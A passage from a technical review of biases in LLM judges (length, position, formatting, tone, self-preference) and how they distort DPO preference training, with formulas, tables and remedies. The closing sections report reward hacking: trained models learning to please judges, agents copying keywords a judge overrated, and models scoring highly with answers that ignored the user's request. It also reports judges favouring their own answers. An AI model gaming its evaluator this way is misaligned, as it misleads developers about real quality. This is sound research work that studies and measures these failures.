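Hou and colleagues separate length from content in a similar way for text, using scientific questions. Their statistical model estimates the effect of length while holding other features fixed, including unique content, meaning how much of an answer's content is missing from its rival. For the human voters, an answer one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. One standard deviation more unique content made an answer 4.2 points more likely to win, so the voters apparently valued what the extra words contained.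 Two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers even with content held fixed, while Skywork did not.

The direction of the bias has also changed. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo pad answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answers, but all five 2026 judges marked them down. When the better answer was padded, it lost more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance with each of the five. The researchers count this as a bias because the prompt told the judges to ignore length, but a developer who wants concise answers might consider it good judgement.

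Many older tests would miss this reversal because they add padding only to the worse answer. In that setup, a judge that penalizes padding looks unbiased or even unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues recommend adding each cue to one answer and then to the other.

### How length-controlled scoring works

Length-controlled scoring estimates how a comparison would have turned out if both answers had been the same length. A developer first fits a regression to many verdicts. In its simplest form, it is

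$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(q + \lambda d)$$

where $d$ is how much longer answer A is than answer B, $\lambda$ is the estimated effect of length on the verdict, and $q$ is everything else that favours A. Setting $d$ to zero then removes the length term and leaves $\sigma(q)$.

For example, let A be a newly trained policy and B the model it started from. Suppose the regression gives $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$ per 100 tokens. If the policy's answer is 100 tokens longer, its predicted chance of winning is σ(0.4), or 60 percent. At equal length, it is σ(0.1), or 52 percent, so most of the apparent improvement came from writing more. The length-corrected AlpacaEval scores quoted earlier use this idea with a more detailed regression.

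The method was designed for win rates, which summarise hundreds of comparisons, but a developer could apply it to single labels if the judge gives probabilities. Suppose the judge gives a 55 percent chance to an answer that is 100 tokens longer than the other. Its log-odds are 0.2, and subtracting the length term of 0.3 leaves −0.1, or 48 percent, so the shorter answer would become the chosen one. At 80 percent, the log-odds are 1.4, so the longer answer would still be chosen after the correction.

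But the regression doesn't show why longer answers tend to win. Unless it also controls for content, $\lambda$ includes the value of fuller answers, and subtracting it penalises an answer for being complete. The correction is safest when the extra length adds little information, as with repetition and long introductions.

A length filter, such as the one in the LLM-jp-4 pipeline, is cruder but needs no probabilities. It limits how much the policy can learn about length from any single pair. It also discards pairs in which a short answer rightly beat a long one, which are the pairs that teach a policy when to stop.

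### Formatting, tone and the effect of reasoning

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 biases with one method. For style biases, they took pairs of answers that people had labelled and had a language model remove a feature, such as attractive formatting, from the better answer and add it to the worse one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better. They then counted how many of a judge's previously correct verdicts became wrong. For position, they moved the better answer from first place to second.

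The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that each change turned into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues classify the first three judges as reasoning models.

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
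| Qwen3 8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 26.9 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps against bias. Their figures support this for position but not for length. A cleaner comparison by Jayarao and colleagues also supports it for position, since switching on one small model's reasoning made its verdicts more stable when the answers were swapped. Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model, lost fewer correct verdicts to length than DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini did, and fewer to formatting than any of the three reasoning models. Its overall figure is almost the same as theirs.

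Reasoning may affect position bias and length bias differently. A judge that compares both answers point by point before deciding is less influenced by their order. But its analysis can easily turn length into a reason to prefer an answer, for instance by praising the longer one as more thorough. The table also covers different models of different sizes, all from 2025 or earlier, and does not subtract verdicts that changed by chance.

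Replacing a prompted judge with a learned reward model removes bias from the order of the answers, because the reward model scores each answer separately, but it doesn't remove bias from formatting. Of the seven reward models Zhou and colleagues tested, the best two lost 20 to 22 percent of their correct verdicts to formatting, and the other five lost 35 to 50 percent.

Formatting is also sometimes a valid reason to prefer an output. Numbered steps make a repair guide easier to follow but would be out of place in a condolence letter. A judge prompt can specify when structure helps, but telling the judge to ignore all formatting would keep it from taking these differences into account.

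Tone is one area where newer judges have not improved. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the change in tone affected the 2026 judges at least as much as the older ones. In the tests that added padding or an emotional tone, the average accuracy of the five 2026 judges fell from 94–98 percent to 77–84 percent. Part of this drop may reflect sound judgement, because the two answers in each pair were equally correct and differed only in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make a clear answer less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that some damaged the answers more than others. Human ratings of the rewritten answers would show how much of the drop was sound judgement.

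### Self-preference

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may be better. Comparing the scores it gives itself with those it gives other models can't show which explanation is right. Comparing its scores directly with human scores can also mislead, because either the judge or the humans may give higher scores to every model.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with both problems by using human scores as a measure of quality. In simplified form, their regression is

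$$\text{judge's score} = \delta + \beta \times \text{human score} + \gamma \times \text{own answer} + \text{error}$$

Here $\delta$ is the judge's leniency, $\beta$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and $\gamma$ is its self-preference. "Own answer" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if not. In the researchers' illustration, $\delta$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

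Nine models from 2023 and 2024 wrote answers to 596 requests and then graded all the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even after the correction for quality, and they also favoured answers by other models from their own companies. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models.

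The correction depends on how accurate the human scores are. Three people scored each answer on each quality, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Most scores were near the top of the range, which lowers this kind of agreement measure but also leaves little information about which of two good answers is better. If the human scores miss part of the real difference in quality, the regression will count that part as self-preference.

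For DPO, the bias matters most when the answers in a pair come from different models and the judge, or a closely related model, wrote one of them. This can happen in a pipeline such as *Tulu 3*, which collects answers from several models. When the policy writes all the answers, as in LLM-jp-4, the judge can't favor its own answer over another model's. A related bias could still apply there, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable.

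### A wrong verdict with the right information inside

Mukherjee and Sitaram asked whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information needed to give the right one. Their main test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where each pair of answers is built so that the one that looks better is worse. Averaged over both answer orders, the 50 judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. On LLMBar's easy pairs, the median judge scored 89 percent.

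The researchers then left the judges unchanged and trained a small classifier on their activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. The classifier learned from some of the human labels and predicted the rest with 84.6 percent accuracy.

The classifier could have done well by learning to detect length, since the rule "always prefer the shorter answer" scores 79.9 percent on these pairs. To rule this out, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before training it. Accuracy fell to 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent for a classifier trained on shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contain information about what people preferred that goes beyond these surface features and is missing from their verdicts.

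The researchers claim only that a classifier can read information about the right answer from the judge's activations, not that the judge uses this information to decide, so the result does not show that a judge "knows" the right answer and then overrules itself. They also took each verdict from the probabilities the judge gave to the possible verdicts, so the result may not carry over to a judge that first writes a long analysis.

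The classifier hardly helped on ordinary pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the eight benchmarks. The second column is for a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Classifier on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
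| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

The gain was large only where length alone predicted the human label well. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that reading the activations is not worth the effort when the length-only classifier scores below roughly 75 percent. A developer can run this check on a few hundred labelled pairs before building anything else.

The method needs a model whose activations the developer can read, which rules out most commercial judges. A classifier trained on one benchmark also failed on others without new labels. The researchers trained small policies with DPO on the classifier's labels, and the benefit was clearest on the adversarial pairs.

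### What instructions, procedure and retraining fix

Telling a judge to ignore a bias changes some verdicts, but not reliably. Running the judge on each pair in both orders removes the effect of position, but not the effects of length and style. Retraining the judge can reduce several biases at once, although it may turn a bias toward some feature into a bias against it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the less resource-intensive remedies on six judges and four benchmarks, including the two where length predicts the label. The figures are average accuracies.

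| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One verdict | 56.8% |
| Majority of five verdicts | 58.1% |
| Average over both orders | 60.0% |
| Prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position | 61.7% |
| Small classifier on activations, trained on 256 labels | 68.2% |

The length instruction did slightly better than averaging over both orders, and it needed no second run. It was still 17 points behind the classifier on the two sets where length misleads. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence against length bias to their prompt for scientific questions, the effect was smaller, and at least 97 percent of each judge's decisions stayed the same. This may be because half the pairs in the first experiment came from sets in which length strongly predicts the label, so the instruction had more mistakes to correct. Instructions about position are no more dependable, since the typed decision models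 all received one and kept their position bias.

An instruction is easy to add and so worth including, but a developer should not assume that it worked. A definition of useful detail gives the judge more guidance than an order to ignore length.

Changing the procedure works best when it targets the cause of the error. Averaging over both orders cancels position bias because each response appears once in each slot. It doesn't cancel length bias, because the longer response is longer in either order, and on the adversarial LLMBar pairs averaging lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 45.6 percent. Taking the majority of five verdicts mainly reduces chance variation, so it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

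Zou and colleagues had the judge correct the errors in both answers, merge the corrected versions into one text, and then compare the original answers with it. The correction step makes the judge check details that it would otherwise have credited. For GPT-4o, this cut length bias from 32.9 to 20.3 points and raised accuracy from 66.5 to 75.8 percent, though again on questions about images. When the judge instead wrote its own reference answer without seeing the two candidates, length bias fell further, to 16.9 points, but accuracy was 65.1 percent, slightly below the original 66.5, because the judge rejected correct details that its reference did not mention.

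Editing a judge's activations can have the same result. In 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in the activations that carries information about length. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11 but did not change agreement with the human labels, so a judge without the bias still needs a better basis for its decision.

Retraining can make a judge less susceptible to these biases. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors but had an appealing feature, such as confident wording or attractive formatting. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs that included these answers, first to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. The share of correct verdicts that the 12 biases overturned fell from 26.9 to 10.8 percent. The same training without the extra answers lowered it only to 20.7 percent. However,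 the judge trained with the extra answers scored slightly lower on four general tests, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, than the one trained without them.

These results suggest that the training overshot. It raised the judge's accuracy from 71.8 to 72.1 percent on unaltered pairs, and from 61.4 to 77.4 percent on pairs with a misleading feature. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both, but this one did better when the worse answer was, for example, longer or more attractively formatted. The training data emphasised the style features only in rejected answers, so the judge may have learned to treat them as a sign of a bad answer. The test also places them on the worse answer, so it would reward that habit. Labels from such a judge could teach a policy to avoid useful structure or detail.

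Yang and colleagues also retrained a judge on pairs altered in order, length, format and other ways. The 8B version's agreement with people on one test rose from 69.6 to 76.8 percent. Leaving out the training stage aimed at bias still gave 75.7 percent, so most of the gain came from other parts of the training.

Retraining can also damage skills that the new data does not reinforce. When Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the parameters of a 24B judge on 3,349 human labels, its accuracy rose slightly on most of the test pairs but fell from 71.6 to 56.9 percent on safety pairs. They used a standard recipe without tuning it, so a more careful one might avoid the loss. In a separate comparison, training only a small set of added parameters raised average accuracy from 55.0 to 72.4 percent. Accuracy on the adversarial LLMBar pairs rose from 43.7 to 88.1 percent, although a judge could achieve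 most of that gain by learning to prefer the shorter answer. To prevent this shortcut, a developer can include training pairs in which the longer or more elaborate answer is better.

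## What do labelling errors do to a model trained with DPO?

Random labelling errors weaken the preferences a model learns through DPO but usually don't reverse them. Systematic errors, such as a judge's tendency to choose longer answers, teach the model a wrong preference, and DPO can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the model. A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show which kind of error it makes. Several published remedies assume that the errors are random, and at least one can make a systematic error worse.

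### Labels flipped at random

Suppose answer A is always better than answer B, but a judge marks B as the chosen answer with probability $e$, for reasons unrelated to either answer. Let $m$ be the DPO margin in favour of A. Over many such labels, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

The correct labels push the margin up and the flipped ones push it down. The two forces balance when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, so the policy's implicit preference for A matches the share of labels that favour A. The margin at that point is

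$$m^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The margin settles at 2.20 when 10 percent of labels are flipped, at 0.85 when 30 percent are flipped, and at zero when 50 percent are flipped. If no labels are flipped, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the margin never settles.

Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(\text{margin}/\beta)$. The table assumes a $\beta$ of 0.5 and a starting model that is equally likely to write either answer.

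| Labels flipped | Margin | Odds of A multiplied by | Chance of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 81 | 99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 16 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |

More pairs can make up for random flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive an upper limit on how much reward a policy loses when the loss corrects for flips. For a simplified class of policies, it is proportional to

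$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ the number of policy parameters. Keeping this limit the same takes about 1.6 times as many pairs with 10 percent flips as with none, and 6.25 times as many with 30 percent.

### A consistent preference for longer answers

Now suppose both answers in every pair are equally good, and the judge picks the longer one 65 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these labels imply that the longer answer's reward is higher by ln(65/35) = 0.62. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal DPO solution multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.62/0.1}$, or about 490. A model that started out writing the long and short versions equally often would then write the long one 99.8 percent of the time.

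This effect depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 3.4, and the long version would appear 78 percent of the time. At $\beta = 1$ the policy would match the judge's 65 percent. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range, where the amplification is strong. DPO amplifies correct preferences in the same way, which is partly why it works.

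The factor of 490 is the limit for unlimited data and full convergence, which real training doesn't reach. In the earlier worked example, the odds changed by a factor of about 20 when the margin was only 0.3. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, and describe how the damage depends on the noise rate, the data and the number of samples. But more data and longer training bring the policy closer to the limit, so they strengthen a length bias instead of averaging it out.

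A systematic error can also reverse a preference. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, and without a length bias the judge would prefer it with log-odds of 0.5. A bias of 0.62 towards the longer answer lowers the log-odds to −0.12, so the judge picks the better answer only 47 percent of the time and DPO trains the model to favour the worse one. Uniformly random flips can't do this unless they affect more than half the labels.

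### Experiments with added noise

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested how much label noise DPO can tolerate in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They treated the scores of an 11B reward model as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair. A 770M policy wrote eight answers to each request, which made four pairs. They corrupted 5 to 50 percent of the labels and trained the policy on the labelled pairs. The reward model then compared the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model.

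At noise rates below 30 percent, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, an extra 10 points could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45 percent of labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half of the comparisons. The calculated chances in the table above are not win rates, but they follow a similar curve with the same $\beta$ of 0.5, falling by 5 points at the first step and 19 at the last.

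The theory fails at 50 percent noise, where the margin should be zero and the policy should not change. The trained policies instead did worse than the starting model, possibly because they learned accidental patterns that a limited set of random labels still contains.

Gao and colleagues used three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that were more likely when the answers were close in quality, and random errors in each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate. But none consistently favoured a feature such as length, so a developer can't use these results to predict the effect of a biased judge.

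### Length growth under DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that even a slight length difference in the data can lead to much longer answers. They trained a 2.8B model on human labels. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summary data. After standard DPO, the trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. A smaller $\beta$ led to longer answers, as the theory predicts.

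On dialogues, most of this growth in length came within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which point answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for length and failed to learn subtler qualities.

The simple formula doesn't fully explain the growth. The researchers examined the policy's implicit reward for an answer, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the training data, but length accounted for 30 to 46 percent of its variation on answers the policy had written itself. A developer who checks only held-out pairs from the original data could therefore miss the problem, and also needs to measure the length of new answers.

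Biased labels may not be the only cause of long outputs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's training process is itself sensitive to length. The paper's modified loss, which changes how an answer's likelihood is calculated, shortened outputs by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance.

### Mistakes about the best answer

A labelling error can put a poor answer in the chosen position, a good answer in the rejected position, or both. Pan and colleagues tested which position matters more. A learned reward model ranked five answers to each request, and they trained an 8B model with DPO on different combinations of chosen and rejected answers. The figures below are length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for the UltraFeedback requests. The starting model scored 12.7.

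| Fixed answer | Varied answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best as chosen | Rejected: worst, fourth, third, second | 36.5, 34.5, 34.2, 33.6 |
| Worst as rejected | Chosen: fourth, third, second, best | 25.8, 26.7, 30.9, 36.5 |

When a judge scores several answers per request, a mistake about which is best is likely to do more harm than a mistake about which is worst. Using the fourth-best answer instead of the best as the chosen answer lowered the score by 10.7 points, while using the second-best instead of the worst as the rejected answer lowered it by only 2.9. In a separate experiment, better chosen answers raised the score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap within pairs stayed about the same. Widening the gap with the same chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

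However, the chosen answer doesn't have to be excellent. Even training on pairs of the fourth-best and worst answers doubled the starting score, which fits the earlier finding that a policy can learn from the difference between two weak answers. The advantage of good chosen answers was smaller and less consistent on most other benchmarks. Because a reward model defined quality and a GPT-4 model judged AlpacaEval, some of the measured gain may reflect preferences the two models share.

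### One set of pairs with three sets of labels

Mukherjee and Sitaram make the most direct comparison of good and bad labels. They trained a policy with DPO on each of three sets of labels for the same pool of pairs: a judge's verdicts, the output of the small classifier that reads the judge's activations, and human labels. The table shows the percentage of held-out pairs on which each policy's preference matched the human label.

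| Pairs and judge | Policy size | Judge's verdicts | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar adversarial, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 46.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| LLMBar adversarial, Qwen 7B | 3B | 62.5 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 90.6 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 9B | 1.5B | 94.0 | 95.1 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen 7B | 3B | 92.3 | 93.4 | 96.3 |

On the adversarial pairs, only about 53 percent of the judge's labels were correct, and the smaller policy trained on them did no better than guessing. Using the classifier's labels closed about 90 percent of the gap in score between training on the judge's verdicts and training on human labels for that policy, and 63 percent for the larger one. With only 80 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, but for the smaller policy, the classifier's advantage over the judge's verdicts is too large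 to be due to chance.

RewardBench 2 shows how a policy can become more accurate than its labels. The average judge was right on only 68 percent of these pairs, yet the policies trained on verdicts scored above 90 percent. The two judges used here may have been better than average. But length alone predicts nearly all the human labels for these pairs, so a policy could also learn to follow length from labels that were right more often than wrong, because the scattered mistakes would cancel out.

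The classifier's labels had an advantage of 2.9 points on RewardBench 2 with 256 or 512 training pairs, and 1.1 points with 1,387. The researchers count the 1.1-point difference as a tie because a second run found no difference.

This experiment measures how well a policy ranks existing answers, but not whether the policy writes better ones. The classifier learns from human labels, so it is most useful when a developer has a few hundred of them and many more pairs to label.

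### Losses designed for random flips

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair and $\varepsilon$ is the developer's estimate of the flip rate, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term is the loss with the labels reversed. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the loss for a single pair is lowest at a margin of 2.20, so one wrong label can't push the margin in the wrong direction indefinitely.

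Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that smoothing still leaves the learned preference biased on average. Their noise-corrected loss, called robust DPO, subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the flips are random and $\varepsilon$ matches the flip rate, this loss equals the error-free loss on average. In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so the researchers suggest tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out data.

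The next table compares both losses in two cases, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1. In the first case, people prefer one answer 80 percent of the time, but 10 percent of the labels are flipped at random. The second case is the length example with $\beta$ at 0.1. The percentages are the preferences each loss trains the policy towards.

| Loss | Random flips | Length bias | Odds of the longer answer multiplied by |
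|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 80% | 50% | 1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 74% | 65% | 490 |
| Label smoothing | 69% | 62% | 130 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 80% | 69% | 2,700 |

The noise-corrected loss recovers the true preference in the first case but strengthens the length bias in the second, because it treats some of the labels favouring the shorter answer as accidental flips and compensates for them. Label smoothing weakens the length bias a little, but only because it weakens every preference, including the correct ones.

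Ray Chowdhury and colleagues report that their noise-corrected loss was more robust than ordinary DPO and label smoothing on film reviews and dialogues with added noise. *CompassDPO* (2026) later tested several methods on safety data with up to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random. Performance fell more slowly with label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss, but still noticeably. The best existing method was Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which adds a setting that controls how much each pair counts during training.

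The method introduced in *CompassDPO* did best in the paper's own test. It reduces the parts of an update that conflict with the policy's current preferences, which makes sense if most conflicting labels are mistakes. But if the judge is biased towards length, the policy may already prefer long answers, and the labels that conflict with that preference may be the ones that correctly favour a short answer.

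### Dropping close pairs

Developers can also remove pairs whose labels are uncertain. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs where the reward model's scores implied a confidence above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs but still improved the policy when the errors were concentrated in close pairs or came from noisy scores. It did not help with uniform flips, because those are just as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the results worse.

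The test favoured filtering because the confidence came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels. A developer usually has only the judge's own confidence, which includes its biases. Suppose the better answer's merits give it log-odds of 1 of being preferred, and the judge adds 0.62 to whichever answer is longer. If the better answer is longer, the judge's confidence is 83 percent and the pair passes a threshold of 80 percent. If the better answer is shorter, the confidence is only 59 percent and the pair is dropped. Both labels are correct, but filtering keeps only the pair in which the longer answer won.

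Restraining the model more strongly during training did not solve the problem either. In the same experiments, a larger $\beta$ did not reduce the harm from noise and sometimes increased it. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training, clearly made the results worse. A larger $\beta$ does limit length growth, but it also limits the changes the developer wants.

### Correcting for length

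The simplest correction for length is to balance the data. If the longer answer wins 650 of 1,000 pairs and the answers are equally good, randomly dropping 300 of those 650 pairs leaves 350 wins for each side. Equal win counts aren't enough if the longer answers that win are 200 tokens longer and the shorter answers that win are only 10 tokens shorter, so the developer should balance wins among pairs with similar length differences. Balancing removes useful information if the longer answers were better. Rough balance may not be enough either, since the dialogue data that led to answers twice as long had an average length difference of only four tokens.

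Park and colleagues correct the loss instead. They add a length term to the margin $m$ inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the longer answer has 62 extra tokens, the term is 0.62 when that answer is chosen. That term fully accounts for the 65 percent preference in the length example, so the policy learns nothing from it and its margin stays at zero.

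In the general case, the length correction changes how strongly each pair updates the policy. With a margin of 0.3, a pair's ordinary weight is 0.43. The correction lowers it to 0.29 if the chosen answer is 62 tokens longer, and raises it to 0.58 if the chosen answer is 62 tokens shorter. Labels that favour shorter answers therefore have more effect on the policy.

In the experiments, the correction kept answers much closer to the starting model's length without significantly changing win rates. Corrected policies with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of uncorrected policies with a $\beta$ of 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20 percent better on dialogues and 15 percent better on summaries. Like length-controlled scoring, the method can penalise useful detail if $\alpha$ is too high.

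A length term doesn't correct a judge's preference for confident wording or attractive formatting, and developers can write similar terms only for features that a program can measure. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tries a more general approach, training the policy to match reward models' scores instead of fitting the labels directly. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, but it requires developers to train reward models, which DPO avoids.

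## Does the trained model learn to please the judge?

The trained model can learn to please the judge, and the risk depends mainly on whether the judge keeps scoring the model's newest answers. One round of DPO on stored pairs mostly strengthens preferences already in the labels. When the judge scores new answers throughout training, the model can also learn to write unanticipated answers that the judge rates far too highly. In an experiment from March 2026, some models earned high scores from two different judges with answers that did not do what the user asked.

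### Why a rising score can stop meaning better answers

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the judge's score while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in learned reward models. Asking people at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

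*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The balance between quality and bias can shift during training. Suppose there is no noise, and quality and bias vary independently across a policy's answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. When one answer outscores another, quality accounts on average for 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 80 percent of the difference.

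Suppose training has removed most of the bad answers, so quality varies by only 0.25 while bias still varies by 0.5. Quality now accounts for 20 percent of the difference, and the labels mostly reward the bias. If the feature the judge overrates also makes answers worse, as padding does, quality falls while the score keeps rising.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which agents improved themselves against a judge's score. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and the optimisation ended up copying them because that raised the score more easily than precise work did. Nothing in the record of changes pointed to the judge's weakness.

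A judge that gives every answer two extra points doesn't cause over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by the same amount throughout training, so it can't make a stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. A widening gap between the two judges is therefore a useful sign of over-optimisation, but it won't appear if both judges overrate the same thing.

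### One round on stored pairs

With stored pairs, the judge never evaluates the answers that the policy generates during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) still reports over-optimisation. The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

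Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model. With a small $\beta$, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then worsened over the rest of the pass. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better. Park and colleagues' length correction did not prevent the decline.

The win rates followed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reward models:

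$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in quality, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, quality rises until $d$ reaches 2.7 and returns to its original level at 7.4.

Part of the explanation is that the DPO loss compares only the two answers in each pair and does not constrain the probabilities of other answers. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write "Dolphin and shark" and the longer answer with three animals, and the data contain two labels, one preferring each answer. The loss is lowest when the policy also gives the two answers equal probability. The policy could give them 49.5 percent each, or it could give them 0.5 percent each and put the other 99 percent on unjudged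 answers. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues saw probability move from both answers in the data to sequences outside the data.

People had labelled the pairs and no judge guided the drift, so this isn't quite learning to please a judge. The drift matters to a developer who uses judge labels because the obvious check, how accurately the policy ranks labelled pairs, can miss it. That accuracy had little or no relation to the quality of what a DPO policy wrote.

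### When new answers go back to the judge

In repeated DPO, the policy answers a set of requests, the judge labels the answers, DPO produces a new policy, and the new policy answers the next set. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, with Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each request and scored each one from 0 to 5 under a written prompt, averaging three scoring attempts. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. After DPO on 3,964 pairs, the new model repeated the process and trained on 6,942 pairs.

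According to GPT-4, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo on 9.9 percent of requests before DPO, 15.4 percent after one round and 20.4 percent after two. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend. The model's accuracy as a judge, measured against human rankings, rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent.

But the final model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the original's, and the win rates were not adjusted for length. Scores on maths and reasoning improved less than those on writing and the humanities. In each round, Claude 2 compared saved versions of the policy to decide when to stop training, so the model was not the only judge. Yuan and colleagues did not settle whether the process could lead a model to exploit its own scoring.

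A fixed judge with a fixed prompt does not improve during training, so later work tried to improve the judge along with the policy. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), when the judge stays the same while the policy improves, its feedback stops getting better and the policy starts to exploit it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trained the model's judging skill and added a control on length, which brought its judgements closer to those of GPT-4 and of people. In simulations with learned reward models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold standard, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

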